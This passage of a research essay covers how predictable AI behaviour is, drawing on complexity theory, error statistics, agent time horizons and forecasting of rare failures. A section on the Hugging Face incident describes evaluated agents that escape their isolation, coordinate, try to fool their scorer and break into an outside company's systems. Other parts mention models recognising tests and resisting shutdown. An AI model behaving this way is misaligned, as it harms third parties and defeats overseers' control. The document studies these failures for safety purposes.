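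Part of the remaining error is due to chance, since Evans notes that repeating an experiment with the same model and data gives different amounts of misalignment. Some may come from features that nobody has identified yet. The rest could be irreducible in Wolfram's sense, meaning that the only way to learn the outcome is to run the process. This is possible for subliminal learning, where the calculation gives the direction of the change but finding its size may require carrying out the training steps.

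The known surprises are also a biased sample, because researchers found them with experiments that a small team could afford. Such experiments could not reveal a side effect that appears only after the full pretraining of a very large model.

To establish that a side effect is computationally hard to foresee, researchers would have to give a forecaster the starting weights, the data and the random seed, and show that every method that uses much less computation than training still fails. None of these studies does this. For fine-tuning, the difficulty has limited practical importance because a developer can usually train the model and test it. For a new frontier model, that would mean completing the whole training run, so the developer could test the system only after building it.

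## Does step-by-step reasoning make behaviour harder to predict?

Anyone with a trained model's weights can find its answer to a question by running it, but the run may be long. Since 2024, developers have trained language models to write out a chain of thought before answering, and these intermediate steps may take thousands of tokens. An agent's run is usually longer still, because it alternates reasoning with actions. To know the result before the run ends, a forecaster needs a method faster than the run, and computational irreducibility would rule out such a method.

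### One pass through a transformer

A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. Each layer handles all the input tokens at once, so a longer input needs more processors but not more steps in sequence.

Merrill and Sabharwal turned this into a theorem about threshold circuits in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its input bits are 1. A transformer layer mostly multiplies and averages short numbers, which a few layers of threshold gates can do. If the numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, the whole forward pass fits in a circuit whose depth doesn't depend on n and whose number of gates grows only polynomially with n. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

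The theorem limits what a single pass can compute, but it doesn't make the output easy to predict for someone without the weights. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed in 1997 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, circuits in TC0 can produce outputs that are indistinguishable from random ones by any feasible test. The theorem also applies only to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so one pass may still solve short instances of problems outside TC0.

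### What a written chain adds

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. In a model with 100 layers, a chain of 10,000 tokens can therefore involve up to a million layers of computation, one after another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves along its tape. The transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current position. It then uses attention to find the most recent token that records a write at that position, which gives the symbol the machine will read next.

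Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate a chain of t tokens in polynomial time, so transformers whose chains have polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual normalisation step. The chain also has to be long, since a standard type of transformer that writes only about log n tokens still can't solve anything outside TC0, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

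Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can solve more problems with even slightly longer chains. For example, on inputs of length n, some problem can be solved with about n^1.1 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. So a transformer that must predict another system using a much shorter chain than that system uses will fail on some problems. Unlike most results in this area, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. But it applies only to the number of tokens in a chain, so it doesn't rule out a different kind of predictor that finishes sooner by using many processors at once.

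### Can more processors save time?

Some long chains do have a fast parallel shortcut. Suppose each row of a table with a million rows names another row, and the task is to start at row 1 and make a million jumps. Following the jumps in order takes a million steps. With a million processors, one round can find where two jumps lead from every row. The next round combines those results to find where four jumps lead, the one after that finds eight, and 20 rounds cover more than a million jumps.

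No comparable method is known for the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit of logic gates on a given input. A model can solve it step by step, writing down each gate's value after the values it depends on. Like predicting Rule 110, this problem is P-complete. Most theorists therefore think that polynomially many processors can't always bring the time down to a power of log n, though nobody has proved even the weaker claim that TC0 is smaller than P. If they are right, there are chains of reasoning whose results no predictor can find much sooner by adding processors.

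"Much sooner" has a technical meaning here. P-completeness does not rule out cutting the time from t to √t, which would turn a million steps into a thousand. P-completeness also concerns elapsed time rather than total work, so a predictor with enough time can still get the answer by running the model.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that inherently serial problems are common in practice. These are problems that no circuit of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth (at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the input size) can solve. The researchers hypothesise that progress in reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems requires more sequential computation, and that more parallel computation won't be enough. Part of their evidence is an experiment on four sets of maths problems, in which longer chains of reasoning gave better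 results than a majority vote among shorter ones using the same total number of tokens.

That experiment shows that longer chains were a better use of tokens than voting, but some third method might be faster than either. The theoretical evidence is about worst cases, as Liu and colleagues say. They accept that a parallel method may handle most of the instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. In their example, a primary-school arithmetic word problem can be written as a kind of circuit. Evaluating arbitrarily large circuits of that kind is P-complete, but typical primary-school problems take fewer than ten steps, so a network with dozens of layers might do them in one pass.

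Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is linking these worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models. Nobody has measured how often the reasoning chains that models write have a shortcut.

### Early signs of failure

A predictor may not need the full answer to forecast whether that answer will be wrong. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested how early in a chain such a forecast is possible. They measured the model's uncertainty at each token, for example by the gap in probability between the two most likely choices. A simple classifier then predicted wrong answers from the averages and maxima of these measures over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the full chain.

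In 14 of 23 combinations of model and question set, the best forecast used only an early part of the chain. Thoria and colleagues call these committed failures, because they think the model settles on a wrong approach early and sticks to it. In the other nine, the full chain generally gave the best forecast, which they interpret as a sign that uncertainty builds up throughout the chain.

The early advantage was small, averaging 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding failures without raising false alarms. Thoria and colleagues also picked the best early cut-off after seeing the results, and counted a case as committed only if that cut-off beat the full chain, so all 14 committed cases showed a gain by definition. Averaging over the full chain dilutes the early signal, but later tokens don't destroy information, because the full chain includes its beginning. The more modest finding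 is that, in many cases, uncertainty in the later tokens added little to the forecast.

A forecast that doesn't improve after the first few hundred tokens can save computation but may still be poor. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the classifier scored about 0.42. Running the model 15 times and checking how often the answers agreed scored about 0.78, but used many times as much computation as just getting the answer.

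Researchers who can see a model's internal activity may be able to predict its answer before it finishes writing its chain of reasoning. Thoria and colleagues cite work in which the final answer could be read from this activity well before the model wrote it down. This is compatible with the theorems, because a model may write a long chain about a problem that doesn't require one.

### Bias and variance

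When developers let a model choose its tokens at random, two runs on the same question can reason differently and reach different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from such inconsistency. They generally ran each model at least 30 times per question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

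For example, suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one with probability p. With squared error, bias² is 2(1 − p)² and variance is 2p(1 − p), so variance's share of the total error is p. The share is 90% if the model is right nine times in ten and 10% if it is right one time in ten. A high share therefore means that most of the errors are on questions that the model often gets right, not that the error rate is high.

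Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error as the reasoning got longer or the number of actions grew. Questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, even though their accuracy was similar. Length may not be the cause, since a model might write more when its answer is already uncertain.

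For Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, variance's share of the error fell with model size on easy exam questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of a smaller total error.

This kind of unpredictability comes from chance rather than from the amount of computation required, so someone without the random numbers can only estimate how often each answer will occur. In a test with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged, up to 32. Agents often can't use averaging, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone. Instructing models to reason for longer also slightly reduced the share of error due to variance in every model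 tested except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. These experiments mostly used tasks with a known right answer, and how well an agent's goals predict its actions is a separate question.

### How errors add up

If an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Its chance of success falls to 80% after 22 steps and to 50% after 69. To have an 80% chance of completing all 100 steps, it would need about a 99.8% chance of succeeding at each one.

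The result changes a lot if the agent can correct its errors. If it corrects nine in ten, only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

Whether steps fail independently matters just as much. Suppose an agent fails at every step of one task in 100 and succeeds at every step of the other 99. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of the 37% expected if steps failed independently. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. Their method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, and they warn that agents break this assumption because memory and tools link one result to the next.

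### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent that hasn't already failed has the same chance of failing in each additional minute that a task would take a person. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). Setting this to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon.

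METR's figures show a wider gap:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original set of tasks) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours | at least 5 hours 9 minutes |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is almost 11 times its 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview the ratio is at least five. A constant failure rate over the course of a task would give a ratio of about three. METR had already found ratios of four to six for earlier models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

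Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain this. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Although its failure rate is constant within each group, its overall success rate falls to 80% at 21 minutes, because it soon starts to fail on the harder tasks, and to 50% only at about two hours, a ratio of nearly six.

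METR's way of fitting curves limits how much anyone can infer from the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/b), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. The 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 comes from this fitted curve, not from counting successes on 27-minute tasks. If a model does better on long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even if its results on short tasks haven't changed. METR gave this as the reason for Opus 4.5's wide gap.

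The curve is even less reliable at higher success rates. Extended to 99%, it gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon gives about four minutes. METR said in 2025 that it had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. The long horizons are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

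Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rate probably isn't constant, and that it falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon data can't establish this. Either a failure rate that falls during each task or a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, because in both cases the runs that last longest are the least likely to fail next. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these explanations, because they remove differences between tasks.

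*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also provides evidence that failure rates rise, reporting that performance can collapse within 16 self-directed steps. But its projections are hard to interpret because they combine an average success rate of 61% per step with a 42% chance of completing eight steps. If the steps were independent, that chance would be only about 2%.

If tasks vary in difficulty, a forecaster needs to know which kind of task the agent has been given. In the example with two kinds, being able to tell them apart raises the forecaster's best possible accuracy on two-hour tasks from 50% to about 93%. If the failure rate instead changes during a task, it is more useful to watch the run and update the forecast as the agent progresses.

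## Can an agent's goals be used to predict its actions?

Failure rates help a forecaster judge whether an agent will finish a task, but they are little help in predicting what else it will do along the way. People usually predict each other's actions from their goals. If a colleague wants to catch the 8:15 train, we can expect her to be at the station by then without knowing her route. Predicting an AI agent's actions this way would be a shortcut, because the forecaster would skip the agent's long computation and predict only where it will end up.

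### Predicting the win but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that authors can't write realistically about characters much cleverer than themselves, because they can't work out what such characters would do. Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligence starts from the same idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, accepts this idea for individual actions but not for outcomes.

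Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't a contender for the title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their levels apart. He can only forecast either player's next move by looking for the best move himself, so in any position he makes the same forecast for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is still testable, because he expects Kasparov to win a game between them.

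Suppose an observer correctly guesses one in five of Kasparov's moves. The chance of guessing 40 in a row is about 10^−28. Yet the Elo rating system, which measures chess players' strength, forecasts the result of a game well. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−400/400)), or about 0.91 points a game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. The ratings are calculated from the results of earlier games, so forecasting the result doesn't require understanding the moves.

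Hard-to-predict moves don't by themselves make the outcome predictable. A program could pick its moves at random, using the observer's own probabilities for what Kasparov will do. The observer could forecast its moves at least as well as Kasparov's, but the program would probably lose to Mr. G, because it would often play the bad moves that the observer wrongly thought Kasparov might choose.

The forecast that Kasparov will win depends on knowing both his goal and his competence. It fails if someone has paid him to lose, and it is little better than a guess if his opponent is equally strong. It also covers only what the goal specifies, so we can't use it to predict which pieces will be left on the board. With an AI agent, the side effects may matter more than whether it completes the task.

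The forecaster also needs some idea of the agent's options. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice playing against a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. An agent that can write programs and use the internet has far more ways to act outside what its developers had in mind.

### The intentional stance

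The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of forecasting the intentional stance. The forecaster treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it probably believes and wants, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve its goals if its beliefs were true. This is a form of coarse-graining, since the forecaster describes the system only by its beliefs and goals. The forecaster doesn't have to claim anything about what happens inside the system.

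A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) points out that this description can help us predict what bears will do as the climate changes. But a bear that acted as if short days made food scarce might have behaved the same way every winter so far. The two descriptions give different predictions for a warm winter, when the days are still short.

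### Two world models that fit the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind asked how much this ambiguity limits forecasts of AI behaviour. They describe an agent by the cause-and-effect rules that make up its world model, and assume that it always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility, written Y, is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see.

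An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of every possible decision in that environment. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the variables in the environment, P̂ for the agent's probabilities and P for the true ones. The observer knows the true probabilities exactly, as if from unlimited data, and can therefore calculate what a grounded agent will do in the environment where it trained.

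After a distribution shift, the observer may be able to predict less about what the agent will do. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another decision is better in every world model that fits the observations. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

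Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients have a blood pressure reading, coded as 0 or 1, and belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe. The doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes the reading at 1. The table shows who ends up healthy in training, and who would do so on the second drug according to two different world models, A and B:

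| Patient type | Reading in training | Training: treatment 0 | Training: treatment 1 | A: treatment 0 | A: treatment 1 | B: treatment 0 | B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
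| Share healthy | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit all the training observations. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had a reading of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them and the models make the same predictions. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond when their reading is 1, so the models can make different predictions for them. An agent with model A will prescribe treatment 1, while an agent with model B will prescribe treatment 0.

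If the world works as in model A, an agent that has learned model B will choose a treatment that helps 20% of patients over one that would help 80%, even though it knew the effects of both treatments perfectly in training. The observer can't predict the agent's choice or how well its patients will do, so in this case the observer can't even rely on the forecast that a competent agent will succeed.

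### The condition for ruling a decision out

Theorem 1 states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after an intervention like the second drug. Suppose the intervention fixes some variables Z at the value z, and the agent sees inputs c. The observer can rule out decision b if, and only if, there is another decision a for which

E_a[Y | c, z] × P_a(c, z) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) > (E_b[Y | c, z] × P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)).

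P_a and E_a are probabilities and averages observed in training when the agent chose a, and likewise for b. The left side is the lowest utility a grounded agent could expect from a after the intervention, and the right side is the highest it could expect from b. The term 1 − P(z) is the share of training cases in which Z had some other value, so nobody saw what would happen with z. The left side is calculated as if all those cases would now show inputs c and turn out as badly as possible, and the right side as if they would turn out as well as possible. If b's best case is worse than a's worst case, the agent certainly won't choose b.

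In the medical example the agent sees no other inputs, so both denominators equal 1. Treatment 1 helped all the patients with a reading of 1, who made up 40% of the total. Its success rate on the second drug could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on the other 60%. Treatment 0 helped half of the patients with a reading of 1, so its rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

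The result would be different if more patients in training had shown that reading. Suppose they made up a share q of all patients and responded to the treatments as before. Treatment 1 would then help at least q of all patients, and treatment 0 at most q/2 + (1 − q). The observer could rule out treatment 0 if q were above two-thirds. At q = 80%, for example, treatment 1 would help at least 80% of patients and treatment 0 at most 60%.

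More computing power wouldn't help the observer, who already has the exact probabilities and needs only a one-line calculation. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, and the observed behaviour doesn't reveal it. Someone with access to the agent could describe a patient on the second drug and see what the agent prescribes. Bellot and colleagues prove that observations from other environments also narrow the range of possible behaviour.

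The theorem is also a worst-case result, because it covers every world model that fits the data, however odd. An observer with reason to think model A far more likely, perhaps because training favours simple functions, could still make a good forecast, but only a probabilistic one.

### When nobody knows what has changed

The second drug is an unusually clear change because everyone knows which variable it affects and what value it sets. Suppose instead that a hospital tells the AI only that its patients differ in some way from those in training. Theorem 3 covers this case. If the agent knows which variables have changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision in any situation, whatever the agent did before, because the agent may have any view about what the change means.

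Partial information about the shift can help. If the observer and the agent both know how common each input is in the new environment, another of the theorems can sometimes rule out a decision. It rules out neither treatment for the medical AI when the patients are older and 90% of them have a reading of 1, compared with 40% in training. Under this theorem, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.55 on the utility scale, and treatment 0 could be worse than treatment 1 by up to 1, the maximum. These bounds aren't exact, so the agent might be predictable even where the theorem can't rule out a decision.

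All this assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned its own idea of health, which matches the measured one at least 90% of the time when the measured result is good. With the second drug, this raises the bound on how much worse treatment 1 could seem to the agent from 0.4 to 0.64. If nothing connects the agent's idea of health to the measured one, the bound is 1 and the observer can't rule anything out from past behaviour.

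### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

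OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by using one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, which the test's developers hadn't intended. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

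Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they had concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. Early reports, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, instead described the agents as trying to steal the answers to the test. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she expected the same when she joined the investigation.

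The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. An AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It judged that around 60% mainly wanted to understand or access the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail and think the two motives were often hard to separate.

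### What could a forecaster have expected?

Commentators disagree about how surprising the incident was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), calls it "exactly what has been predicted". Cotra lists five things she had got wrong, including the number of agents, their goal and their willingness to help each other. Both can be right, because a general warning that agents will cheat and escape control doesn't specify those details. Neither account is a clean test of forecasting, because Mowshowitz was writing afterwards and Cotra's mistakes were about an attack that had already happened.

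The attempts to cheat were the easiest part to foresee. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, cheating raises such an agent's expected score whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. If being caught carried a penalty of c, cheating would raise the expected score only if that chance were above c/(1 + c), which is one half when the penalty is as large as the reward.

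That calculation assumes that the agents wanted a high score. Training rewards certain results, but an agent may acquire a goal that only resembles them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the agents for exploiting their environment. This was evidence that they would pursue scores by unintended means. CyberScoop reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. A forecaster who knew this could have expected them to keep working on impossible tasks and to cooperate if they found each other.

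The desire for a high score explains less about the agents' cooperation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Many of these had seen the answer and expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they seemed to have little to lose. But others shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some wrote that they wanted to help their peers. One agent, however, abandoned an experiment because it might endanger its own result. Wijk and colleagues report a suggestion that training in collaboration could explain some of the cooperation, but this was outside the scope of their investigation.

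The agents' stated ethical concerns were also a poor guide to their actions. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet more than 90% of those active on the message board at its height took part. One refused completely. Another agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. It complied when one of them vetoed this as social engineering, while the attack on Hugging Face went on. Someone who assumed that the agents would do anything for a higher score would have wrongly expected the email to be sent. Assuming instead that they would respect the limits of the task would have led to wrong predictions about nearly everything else they did.

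Foreseeing the attack itself required knowing what the agents believed. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Anyone who knew their goal and how the scorer really worked would have predicted that they would do so and stop. A better forecast required guessing that the agents would read the paper, draw the wrong conclusion from it and find a way to communicate, and that one of them would come across working login details for Hugging Face.

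These gaps come mostly from missing information and partly from chance. The exact course of events may also have been computationally hard to predict, since it depended on hundreds of agents reacting to each other for days. But nobody has tested whether a method that takes less computation than rerunning the whole evaluation could have reproduced it.

The chess argument suggests that capable agents will get what they want. These agents got into Hugging Face, but ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that, according to OpenAI, none of their work improved their scores. Many runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended them, so we can't tell whether they would eventually have succeeded. Unlike Kasparov, who knows what counts as a win, these agents were wrong about how their work would be scored.

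The models' earlier behaviour was a more specific warning than their goals. According to The Next Web, OpenAI knew in late May that models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

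## What can testing before release say about rare behaviour?

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had already seen agents misbehave in tests. But many pre-release tests find no failures, and the developer has to judge how common failures could still be.

If a model passes 10,000 tests drawn independently and at random from the queries it will receive in use, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of those queries. A model that fails on a fraction p of queries has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n such tests, and for n = 10,000 this chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

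*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure, as many queries as the model would answer in its first three days of use.

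The tests also have to be independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with 100 answers each, they cover only 100 prompts. Even if 3% of all prompts caused a failure every time, there would be a 5% chance that none of those 100 did.

### How tests differ from use

The bound applies after release only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a model always fails on one type of query, which makes up one in 100,000 of the tests but one in 1,000 of the queries after release. Ten thousand tests have a 90% chance of containing no such query. The bound would then be 0.03%, while the actual failure rate in use would be at least 0.1%. This mismatch between tests and use is called a distribution shift, and running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to discover it.

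Some users also search for failures by repeatedly changing prompts that nearly cause one. Their queries are far from random, and, as with adversarial examples, this kind of search can quickly find failures that random testing would almost never hit. Once someone publishes a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 100 of the 10,000 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%. Testers rarely know what share of their tests a model recognises, so they usually can't correct the bound for this.

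### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one the next time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it makes the model produce a specified behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million will almost certainly not produce the behaviour in a single test, but it is still more dangerous than one with a probability of one in a trillion.

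Their method uses these probabilities to forecast the worst query in a much larger set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment with n queries, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n. This is Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
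6. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, and a straight line approximates its upper tail well.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability is then about 0.003% among 10,000 queries, 0.04% among 100,000 and 0.3% among a million. Among a billion queries it is about 9%,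 far higher than the probability for any test query.

In this example, a is about −8 and b is about −28. Jones and colleagues print the formula with the wrong sign for b, which would give 99% for 100,000 queries instead of 0.04%. This is evidently a misprint, because their reported forecasts are often close to the measured values.

Queries that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together make one likely. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query. They also forecast the share of queries whose chance of producing a harmful answer exceeds a given threshold.

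### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, designed to extract instructions for making it. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They made each forecast using 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared it with results from larger sets, which had 10,000 to 90,000 queries for the worst-query forecasts and up to 500,000 for the combined risk. The largest sets reused queries from the original 100,000.

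The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
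| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but some of the probabilities were as low as 10^−40, where an error of that size makes no practical difference. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and the worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

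These figures mostly concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which can be calculated from a single run of the model. But a real user would be just as happy with the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling many complete answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 17 percentage points. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether some query would produce a keyword in more than half of its answers.

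The method also worked on questions that tested whether a model would seek power or try to avoid being shut down. The researchers varied the developer's standing instructions to the model and measured how likely it was to choose the bad option. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the test set made the bad option the more likely choice, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

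Jones and colleagues didn't test the method at the scale of a real deployment. Their larger sets were at most about three orders of magnitude bigger than the test sets, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a jump of six orders of magnitude. They suggest that the bigger jump takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. They also drew test queries and later queries from the same source, and they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

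### Why the line can miss

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed the error in these forecasts mathematically and found that they usually overestimate the risk, even if the tail has exactly the assumed shape. This is partly because the top ten scores are scattered by chance, and the way the method fits its line makes this scatter look like a faster rise.

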